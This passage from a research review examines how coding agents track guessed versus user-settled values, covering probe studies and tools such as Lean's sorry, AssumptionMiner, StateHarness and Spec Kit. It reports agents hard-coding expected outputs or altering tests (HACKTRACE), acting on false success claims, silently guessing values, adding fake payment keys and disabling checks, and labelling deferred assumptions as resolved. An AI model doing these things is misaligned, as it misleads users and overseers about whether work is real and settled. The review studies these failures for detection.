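Silva and colleagues also report that probes could predict the outcome of edits up to about 25 steps ahead. At that distance, the AUC for one model was about 0.55 on one benchmark and 0.65 on the other. Some of this accuracy may come from detecting the current program's label rather than predicting the outcome of a later edit. A program keeps its label until the next edit, and the median run had two edits in 52 steps, so the program 25 steps ahead may often be the current one.

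None of the four properties depends on whether a value is provisional or settled, but the method would suit a study of that distinction because it follows a model through long sessions on real projects.

### Wrong values and guessed values

Probes for correct code have a similar limit. *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2025) compared each model's activations on correct and failed solutions to the same task, and used the difference to score new programs. With this score, the models picked the correct one of four programs 41 to 63% of the time, versus 25% by guessing.

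*On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues, 2026) tested 576 set-ups. The best one for the first benchmark reached 71 to 77%, but a different one was best on the second. The first set-up scored only 16 to 28% when fitted on practice tasks written by a language model.

Ribeiro and colleagues also built pairs of programs that differed in a single fault, such as a constant changed from 5 to 6. On one benchmark, a probe trained on these pairs separated similar pairs well but didn't carry over to ranking ordinary programs. A probe for guessed constants could fail in the same way if researchers trained it only on closely matched pairs.

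In *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) used probes to look for errors in tool calls, where a model asks a program to do something and supplies the values the program needs. They tested 18 open models on 750 requests each. In most of the models they analysed, the probes' AUC was above 0.80 across most layers, where 0.5 is chance. The errors included values that were wrong but of the right type. Probes trained on some kinds of error also detected others.

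But detecting wrong values is different from detecting guesses. In this benchmark the request determines the right value, so a lucky guess counts as correct. If an agent miscopied an agreed rate of 20 per cent as 2 per cent, the probe should flag the error, even though the user had settled the rate. A perfect probe for errors would not flag 20 per cent if the agent had guessed it correctly.

In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a rough proxy for whether agents track provisional values. They trained probes to detect when a model was hard-coding expected outputs or altering tests instead of solving a programming problem. Combined with simple features of the finished files, the probes reached an AUC of 0.997. Without those features, the probes could still raise an alarm before the model had finished writing.

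The prompts had allowed these shortcuts. Under a neutral prompt, only 0.9% of 4,000 runs contained any, though the detectors still worked on runs without the permissive wording. A hard-coded answer is also visible in the code, so the probe may just track what the model is writing. The probe doesn't show whether the model represents that answer as something to replace later.

### When the record contradicts the screen

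The study closest to the distinction between claimed and confirmed status is *Claim Laundering* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues, 2026), which examines small decision models that choose an agent's next action from a fixed list. The researchers gave these models a goal, a record of the agent's actions and the current state of the environment. In one phone task, the record included a claim that the agent had turned on Wi-Fi, but the screen showed it was off. The researchers built matched cases that differed only in what the screen showed.

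After a failed step that the record described as successful, the models stopped, moved on or made a purchase in 53 to 100% of cases, depending on the model and task. Yet probes could often detect the failure from the models' activations. On phone tasks where the record claimed success, the probes reached an AUC of 0.74 to 0.79, while the models' own decisions reached only 0.51 to 0.61. Across all phone cases, a classifier that saw only the text scored 0.59, compared with at least 0.77 for the probes, so the probes weren't relying only on obvious words. In a household game and a shopping task, both the probes and the text classifier were perfect, so those results don't show whether the probes used anything beyond the text.

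Patching helped explain the poor decisions. It showed that information from the screen had reached the point of decision by the middle layers, but the record had more influence in the last layers. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues used the middle-layer signal to block unsupported decisions, which raised task success by 5 to 19 points. Blocking decisions at random helped less in the shopping and phone tasks.

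So a model can contain good evidence against a claim and still act on the claim. A coding agent might likewise act on a summary that lists a guessed tax rate as confirmed. But the phone models had a screen that contradicted the record, and a guessed tax rate has nothing similar to contradict it. The coding agent's model would instead have to represent that nobody supplied the rate.

### Intended words and inserted words

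Models can sometimes use their earlier internal state when they answer questions about what they wrote. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) showed Anthropic's Claude models a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind, then replaced the model's answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When Lindsey asked whether the model had meant to say that, it typically called the word an accident.

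Lindsey then repeated the test but added the activation pattern for the inserted word while the model was processing the original sentence. The model became more likely to accept the word as intentional, and it made up a reason for saying it. Adding the pattern after the inserted word had no similar effect. The model's report therefore depended partly on its state before the inserted word, not only on rereading the text.

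The effect was unreliable, and it was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, which are now several generations old. In a related test, these models detected and named an added concept only about 20% of the time. Woolford and Suzuki describe compaction as disrupting an agent's knowledge of its own intentions, and they note that researchers dispute whether results like these show self-monitoring or just inference from the input.

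G. and Lindsey tested a Llama model in a similar way. They asked it to think of a food, inserted "Haggis is" as the start of its answer, and later asked whether anybody had inserted the opening. Across five such topics, the model gave "yes" a probability of 0.56 to 0.99. They then replaced the stored activations for the user's request with those from a request to describe haggis. The probability fell below 0.01 in four topics and to 0.16 in the fifth. The swap could have the same effect even when they made it after the model had finished its answer, just before it assessed the opening. They didn't test agents, whose own words alternate with files and tool output.

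None of this shows that an agent distinguishes a guess from an agreed value. The agent intends to write `0.20` in both cases, so it could correctly report that the number was its own output without tracking whether the user had approved it.

*Context or Knowledge* (2026) is more relevant because it examines whether a model's answer came from a document it was given or from its own knowledge. The experiment alters parts of the model's stored activations after it answers and before it is asked about the source. This tests whether the model rereads the document to identify the source or relies on a trace left while it was answering. Such a trace could help to tell a rate the user gave in the conversation from one the model guessed from general knowledge. It wouldn't be enough if the user had said "maybe 20 per cent", because that rate comes from the user but is still provisional.

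Stored activations also last only while their text stays in the context, so compaction or a new session would erase the trace of an unmarked guess.

### A matched-program experiment

A more direct test would use conversations that lead to the same program, including the line `TAX_RATE = 0.20`, with the rate described as provisional in some and settled in others.

| Who first mentions 20 per cent | The user settles the rate | The rate stays open |
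|---|---|---|
| The user | "Charge 20 per cent." | "A friend's shop charges 20 per cent. I'll find out ours." |
| The agent | "Yes, 20 per cent is right." | "I'll have to check that with my accountant." |

A simpler comparison, between a user who gives the rate and one who never mentions it, would let a probe succeed by detecting whether the number had appeared before. With all four versions, researchers could train the probe on the first row and test it on the second. They should then test it on silent guesses, other values such as time limits, and ordinary sessions.

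The agent would have to write the line itself, because G. and Lindsey found that models process inserted text differently from text they wrote. Researchers could run each conversation many times and keep the runs that produced the same code.

Researchers would first read the probe as the agent writes `0.20`. A high score there could be misleading if the agent was about to add the comment "assumed", because the probe might be detecting the upcoming word. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) showed how this can happen in puzzles with several possible answers. Just before one model named a wrong candidate, probes identified that candidate 96.6% of the time but the model's final answer only 22.1% of the time, close to chance. The pattern reversed with another model, task and type of probe. To check for this problem in the tax experiment, researchers could exclude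 runs with a comment about the rate and train a second probe to predict the agent's next words.

The second reading should come perhaps forty steps later, when the agent reopens the file to write the revenue report but before anyone asks about the rate. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) warns that a question about an earlier choice may show what a model favours now, because the question can change the answer. A new session with only the files would serve as a check. The text would be identical whether the rate was agreed or guessed, so the activations would be too, and any score above chance would mean that a clue had leaked in.

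To test whether the model uses the signal, researchers could swap the activations at the tax-rate line between a settled and an open conversation, then ask the agent which values still need confirming. If the status stored there matters, the agent should now list the agreed rate and leave out the guessed one. It should still report the rate as 20 per cent, and its answers about other values shouldn't change. Swapping the activations at the user's message would be less informative, because the agent might simply be reading a different message. Researchers could also ask the agent to launch the service instead, to see whether it mentions without prompting that the rate needs confirming.

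If the probe worked when the agent wrote the line but not forty steps later, the agent may have lost track of the guess. If the probe still worked while the agent reported the rate as final, the information was available and the agent failed to use or report it. A failed probe would show less, since the model might store whether a value is provisional in a form that a simple probe can't detect. Han and colleagues checked for this by adding a known signal to the activations and testing whether their probe found it.

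Researchers could run the whole experiment on open models like those Silva and colleagues used. For closed models such as Claude or GPT-6.2 Astra, only the developers have the necessary access.

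## Ways to mark provisional values, and what they achieve

Most people who use a coding agent can't inspect the model's activations, so they depend on what the agent writes down. An agent can ignore or delete a comment, note or label without causing an error. Some markers are harder to ignore because a compiler or proof checker reacts to them. Other methods rely on reminders from the harness, instructions for the agent to flag what it doesn't know, or a second model that looks for guesses.

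### Markers that a compiler or proof checker recognises

In the programming language Rust, a programmer can write `todo!()` in place of code that doesn't exist yet:

```rust
fn tax_rate() -> f64 {
    todo!("ask the user for the tax rate")
}
```

Rust programmers can write `todo!()` in place of code they haven't written yet. The compiler would normally reject a function that is declared to return a number but doesn't, yet it accepts one whose body is just `todo!()`. Rust's *Macro todo* explains that this lets the programmer check the types in the rest of the program. If the running program reaches the marker, it stops with a message that the code is "not yet implemented". Rust's `unimplemented!()` stops the program in the same way, but only `todo!()` implies that somebody plans to write the missing code.

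The compiler doesn't prevent anyone from releasing a program that contains `todo!()`. Clippy, a tool that checks Rust code for common problems, has a rule against using the marker in production code, according to the documentation copied in Klocwork's *RS.CLIPPY.TODO*. However, a project has to turn that rule on.

In Python, a programmer can mark unfinished code with a line that raises `NotImplementedError`. The error appears only when the program reaches that line, and code that catches every error can hide it. Haskell's typed holes are stricter. A programmer can write an underscore where a value belongs, and the compiler then reports what type of value is needed and, by default, doesn't build the program.

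Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, goes further and traces what depends on the unfinished part. Its marker is `sorry`, which stands in for a missing proof. Lean gives a warning whenever a proof uses it, according to the Lean community's *Mathlib Manual*. On Lean Zulip (2024), the chat forum for Lean users, Kyle Miller explained that `sorry` works by invoking an axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof. This axiom, `sorryAx`, can prove anything. The reference manual for Lean adds that the language automatically tracks which axioms each proof depends on, so that people can audit them. For example:

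```lean
theorem step_one : 2 + 2 = 5 := by sorry
theorem step_two : 5 = 2 + 2 := step_one.symm
#print axioms step_two   -- the list includes sorryAx
```

The second theorem doesn't contain `sorry`, and Lean accepts it without a new warning, but the last line shows that it depends on something unproved. In the invoice service, the revenue report multiplies by the guessed tax rate, but nothing in the report's code shows that the rate was a guess.

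Lean also won't evaluate code that uses `sorry`, as Mario Carneiro noted on Lean Zulip (2023). In the same thread, users played with a version of `sorry` that would include a confidence number, and one suggested combining the numbers into a score for a whole result. One example assigns a confidence of 100 to the claim that 1 = 2. Lean could pass such a number along but couldn't check whether it was justified.

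The tracing has had gaps. A user on Lean Zulip (2025) warned that the function for collecting axioms could return an empty list for a proof that used `sorry`. At least one tool for rejecting unfinished proofs relied on that function. Even with these gaps, Lean offers far more tracing than most programming languages.

### Why an ordinary constant gets no protection

A compiler can detect a hole because something is missing. Nothing is missing from `TAX_RATE = 0.20`. The value is a number in a place where a number belongs, and the compiler has no access to the conversation that would show whether the user chose it. Lean wouldn't help here either:

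```lean
def taxPercent := 20
theorem invoice_total : 100 + taxPercent = 120 := rfl
```

This proof is complete and uses no axioms, even though the 20 is a guess. Like the agent's test that an invoice for 100 comes to 120, it shows only that the arithmetic is correct for that rate.

An agent could get the compiler's protection by leaving the rate out, but the service would then stop at the first invoice. In *The `todo` macro in Rust*, a Rust Internals forum thread from before Rust adopted the marker, one contributor pointed out that programmers would still need comments where they wanted unfinished code to keep running. An agent that has to deliver a working invoice service needs its unfinished code to keep running, so it has a good reason to write a number.

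A programmer could borrow Lean's approach by creating a type for guesses. A value such as `Guess(0.20, "request gave no rate")` would work in calculations, but every result computed from it would also be a `Guess`, and the launch script would not run while any remained. The tax column in the monthly report would then be visibly marked as guesses. The agent would still have to recognise that it was guessing, and the type would complicate all the code that handles money. There seems to be no published test of the idea with coding agents.

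### Listing what the code assumes

*AssumptionMiner* (Wu, 2026) removes that last requirement by looking for guesses after the code is written. It defines an implicit assumption as something the request doesn't state but the code treats as true, where at least one alternative would also satisfy the request but make the program behave differently for some input. The guessed tax rate meets this definition because 19 per cent would fit the request just as well but produce different totals.

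The definition also covers many choices that nobody needs to revisit. One of Wu's examples is a function that finds two numbers in a list that add up to a target. Its assumptions include returning the numbers' positions instead of the numbers themselves, and using extra memory to search faster. A programmer might make both choices deliberately and keep them for good. Somebody therefore still has to sort through a list of implicit assumptions to find the provisional values.

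To produce the list, a model reads the request and the code, reasons about which decisions the request didn't require, and writes a record for each. For the tax rate, the record might be:

```json
{
  "id": "A1",
  "category": "T2",
  "description": "Invoices use a tax rate of 20 per cent",
  "rationale": "The request gave no rate",
  "alternatives": ["19 per cent", "a separate rate for each product"],
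  "code_refs": [{"file": "billing.py", "start_line": 1, "end_line": 1}],
  "confidence": 0.9,
  "severity": "high"
}
```

The "confidence" is how sure the model is that it has found an assumption, but a hurried reader could take it to mean that the 20 per cent figure is probably right. The developer can confirm or change each choice in AssumptionMiner's interface, but the record has no field for whether anyone has done so or who made the choice. The category T2 stands for data format, and the other five are input validation, error policy, persistence, performance and security. None of the six naturally fits a business rule such as a tax rate.

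A separate program fills in the line numbers by matching words in the record with parts of the code. Wu tested this on 109 assumptions whose locations two developers had checked. The program's location overlapped well enough with the correct one in 56.9% of cases, and in 64.2% when a model did the matching.

When a developer revises a choice, a model rewrites only the linked lines, with five lines of context on either side. Wu revised one assumption in each of 180 programs and measured how much the text changed, from 0 (identical text) to 1. The targeted rewrites averaged 0.24, compared with 0.55 for regenerating the whole function and 0.31 for asking a model to edit the full code. But only 83.3% of the targeted rewrites compiled, compared with 100% for the other two methods. Wu didn't test whether any of the revised programs behaved correctly.

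Most of the failures came from choices that depended on each other. In one failure, the developer changed how the program scrambled stored passwords, and the related error handling no longer matched. The invoice service's fake payment key and disabled payment check are similarly linked, so changing only the key would leave the check off.

### How complete the lists are

Wu's benchmark has 180 short programming tasks with 676 assumptions, an average of 3.8 per task in code about 11 lines long. GPT-4o wrote the reference lists of assumptions, and two developers verified the lists for 30 tasks. Among models that did not help write the lists, two open models working together scored highest. Their F1 was 0.816 when a record only had to match the category of a listed assumption, and 0.66 when it also had to describe the same decision.

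Of the two models' 689 records, about 560 matched the reference lists by category, but only about 450 matched on the decision itself. Roughly 110 records therefore got credit for the right category while apparently describing a different decision. Suppose an invoice program contains a guessed tax rate and a guessed rounding rule, both in the same category. A record of the rounding rule could count as finding the tax rate, and a user could then approve the list without ever seeing the tax rate.

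At a score of 0.66, about a third of the reference assumptions have no matching record, and about a third of the records match no reference assumption. Users can reject a false record when they see it, but they can't confirm a guess that isn't on the list. An incomplete list might do harm if users assumed that everything else was settled.

The exact figure is uncertain because Wu used an automatic similarity score to judge whether two descriptions meant the same thing, and the score agreed with human judgement on 24 of 30 test pairs. The models are also old, and newer ones may well do better. The benchmark had only five security assumptions, so it offers little evidence about fake keys and disabled checks. Still, the approach found far more assumptions than a program that read only comments and descriptions of functions, which found 18% by category.

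### Records that an agent keeps as it works

AssumptionMiner examines one piece of code at a time, whereas in *StateHarness* (Zou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) the agent maintains a set of files while working on a larger project. It writes four kinds of record. The first contains the starting conditions and a single line on the current problem and the agent's working theory. The second is a log of findings, edits, test results, decisions and rejected assumptions, with reasons. The third lists the callers, tests and documents that a change may affect, and the fourth lists procedures that have repeatedly failed.

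The harness copies the current problem, recent log entries and any warnings into a short brief that the agent can consult. It does this by fixed rules, so no model rewords the entries, as happens in a compaction summary. After every third test run, and after some edits, the harness reminds the agent to update the records. If the agent makes 25 tool calls without opening the brief, the harness sends it. When the agent seems stuck, for instance when it keeps rereading the same file, a separate model session may search the full log for something the agent has overlooked. Before finishing, the agent must review the original request, the noted relationships and any open warnings.

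Zou and colleagues compared this with plain Claude Code on three benchmarks, using Claude Sonnet 5 throughout.

| Benchmark | Measure | Claude Code | StateHarness |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefactorBench | Chains of code reorganisations completed | 29.4% | 35.3% |
| RefactorBench | Checks passed on related imports, calls and documentation | 87.0% | 95.4% |
| Long-Horizon Terminal-Bench | Average reward on five tasks | 0.427 | 0.576 |
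| ChainSWE | Bugs fixed | 35.1% | 39.5% |
| ChainSWE | Inconsistencies left in the project | 60 | 43 |
| ChainSWE | Working tests broken | 16 | 23 |

Some of these gains are probably small in absolute terms. The percentages for completed chains would fit 5 and 6 out of 17, a difference of one chain. The improvement in related imports and documentation is more interesting, because an agent has to remember them after it finishes the main edit. But more tests broke, so keeping records didn't reliably protect work that was already correct.

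The study didn't test the system with one component removed at a time. The system combines the records with reminders, automatic searches, a diagnostic model and instructions about testing, any of which could have produced the gains. In one case, StateHarness led the agent to rerun a wider set of tests, which exposed a fault that plain Claude Code had missed. An instruction to run those tests alone might have exposed the fault.

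Zou and colleagues also didn't measure whether agents kept provisional values apart from settled ones. An agent can write "assumed 20 per cent because the request gave no rate" in the log, but it has to realise that this is worth recording. The automatic search for affected code runs when the agent changes a function's interface or deletes a file, so replacing a fake payment key with a real one wouldn't trigger it. To connect the key with the payment check, the agent would need to have noted the connection when it turned the check off.

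An agent may also record a problem accurately and then not act on it. In one task, an agent reproducing a compression method got results below the target, recorded the shortfall, noted that further calibration might be needed and then stopped. StateHarness doesn't prevent an agent from finishing with open warnings. ChainSWE presents all its bugs in one request and one continuous session, so it doesn't show whether the records would help an agent that started a new session later.

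### Open questions in a specification

An agent can also mark what it doesn't know before it writes any code. In GitHub's Spec Kit toolkit, an agent turns the user's request into a specification, then a plan, a list of tasks and the program. According to Lossless Group's summary of the documentation, the agent must write `[NEEDS CLARIFICATION: …]`, with a specific question, wherever it would otherwise guess. For example, it may not assume that "login" means an email address and password. A checklist then requires that no markers remain before planning begins.

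This marker comes closer than the other proposals to separating provisional from settled values, because it means that the user has yet to decide. Its weakness is enforcement. GitHub's *Spec-driven development with AI* tells users not to move to the next phase until they have validated the current one, but a checklist in a text file can't stop an agent that ticks it wrongly. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, distinguishes an advisory review, which can record a rejection while the work continues, from a gate that blocks the next step. A simple script could turn Spec Kit's checklist into a gate by searching the specification for the marker and stopping the work if it found one.

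The search would have to cover more than the marker, though, because an agent can also pass by writing a guess instead. In a similar workflow, skills.sh's *clarification phase* has the agent count the markers and skip the questions if there are none. If the agent had silently guessed everything in a specification, it would therefore ask no questions.

Limits on the number of questions can also leave guesses unconfirmed. Spec Kit's clarification command asks at most five per session and leaves less important details for the planning phase, according to documentation on Mintlify. In the workflow on skills.sh, the agent asks up to three questions and removes all the markers. It puts the assumptions it deferred under the heading "Clarifications (Resolved)", so anyone who read only the heading would think the user had settled them.

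Some evidence suggests that models find it harder to notice a gap than to ask about it. *IdeaAMBIG* (2026) tests whether models can find and resolve gaps in descriptions of research ideas. Models struggled mainly before writing a question, for instance because they failed to recognise that anything needed clarifying. Their questions could also be too narrow. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol, given the right problem, asked only which of two inputs should carry certain variables, and an answer would have left another necessary setting open. For the invoice service, a comparable question would be whether prices include tax. If the user answered "no", the agent would still have to guess the rate.

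Nobody seems to have tested whether `[NEEDS CLARIFICATION]` markers reduce guessing in coding projects. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) reports that Spec Kit as a whole had received no independent academic evaluation by April 2026. *Spec Kit Agents* (Taghavi and Bhavani, 2026) describes a related experiment that added steps to check each phase against the existing code but did not vary the markers. Over 128 runs on 32 features, these checks raised a model judge's scores by 0.15 on a five-point scale.

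The data for a first study may already exist. *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of 470,795 specification files from public GitHub projects, with each file's change history and a count of its clarification markers. Researchers could use this data to see how long the markers last and what replaces them. They would also need a sample of session logs, because the change histories wouldn't show whether the user or the agent supplied an answer.

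### The tax rate and the payment key

In the invoice service, an agent could raise `NotImplementedError` instead of supplying a tax rate or a key. It could pass its finished code to AssumptionMiner. Or it could begin with a specification containing these lines:

```
Invoices add tax at [NEEDS CLARIFICATION: what rate applies?]
Customers pay by card through [NEEDS CLARIFICATION: which company?]
```

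| Marker | Guessed tax rate | Fake payment key |
|---|---|---|
| `NotImplementedError` | Stops the first invoice until somebody supplies a rate, which may be another guess | Stops the first payment with a clear message, unless other code hides the error |
| AssumptionMiner record | Can reveal the rate even if the agent never noticed guessing it, but may miss it | May describe where the program keeps the key without mentioning that the key is fake |
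| `[NEEDS CLARIFICATION]` | Leads to a question before any code depends on the rate, if the agent notices the gap | Can reveal that there is no payment account, but the agent may still add a fake key later to get the code running |

For the payment key, the Python error adds little if the payment company's rejection of a fake key is already visible. It helps more when the program returns a canned reply whenever a call fails, as DAPLab's journal app did, as long as the canned reply doesn't replace the Python error too.

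With an error in place of the tax rate, the service can't issue an invoice, so the user finds out immediately that the rate is missing. But if the user later opens a new session and asks the agent to get invoicing to work, the agent may replace the error with `return 0.20`, and the tests will pass. The error has then led to the kind of silent guess it prevented in the first session. The compiler won't catch this, because it only checks that there is a number.

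AssumptionMiner could catch the guess at that point if it compared the new code with all of the user's requests. If the user had specified the rate in an earlier session and AssumptionMiner were given only "get invoicing to work", it would list the agreed rate as an assumption too.

The clarification marker lets the user answer before anything depends on the rate. But if the user replies, "I'll ask my accountant," the rate is still open, and Spec Kit's checklist allows planning to begin only when no markers remain. An agent that follows the checklist must wait. If the user wants a working version in the meantime, the agent has to remove the marker to begin planning, and then needs somewhere else to record that 20 per cent is temporary.

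A sensible combination would use the clarification marker first, then a guess that the launch script can detect, and have a model compare the requests with the code to look for unmarked guesses. This suggestion is based only on how the methods work. No study has measured their combined effect, and each extra step would give the user more to read.

### Reading the records and keeping them current

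The biggest drawback may be how much users have to read. At the density in Wu's benchmark, a 300-line program would produce more than 100 assumption records. Real services may have fewer per line, and the severity field would help with sorting, but few users would check a list that long carefully. In interviews, Agarwal and colleagues found that most people using specification tools read the specifications only partially or had other agents review them. Warnings also stop helping if they appear on everything, as Kwon's experiments with notes showed for agents.

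The extra tokens and time that the agents themselves use are easier to measure. StateHarness used 29% more tokens than plain Claude Code on RefactorBench and 42% more on ChainSWE, and these figures don't fully count its diagnostic sessions. One team in the discussions that Agarwal and colleagues collected reported that work that started from specifications took two to three times as many tokens and about twice the time. Much of that would have gone into planning rather than clarification markers, and some people said they saved effort later because they had less rework.

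Markers also differ in how easily they go out of date. A `todo!()` takes the place of the missing value, so supplying the value removes the marker in the same edit. A record in another file, like a TODO comment, can remain unchanged after the value changes. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a specification in which a login session expires after 30 minutes. If somebody later decides on 60 and changes only the code, the specification is wrong. A check can detect the mismatch but can't determine which number people want.

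A record and the code can agree on a value that is still provisional. *The Spec Growth Engine* (2026) criticises tools that let specifications go stale, and proposes a gate that checks specifications against the code. If the specification and the code both contain the guessed 20 per cent, such a gate would pass them.

It might help to record what would make an assumption invalid. Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, argues that systems should do this and proposes measuring "invalidation latency", which is how quickly they detect that an assumption no longer holds. Dykstra suggests that auditors test this by changing something, such as a setting or a dependency. No one has run the experiment yet, but the invoice service would make a simple one. When the agent turned off the payment check, it could record "valid only while PAYMENT_KEY is fake". A researcher would then supply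 a real key, count the steps until the agent turned the check back on, and note whether it launched the service first.
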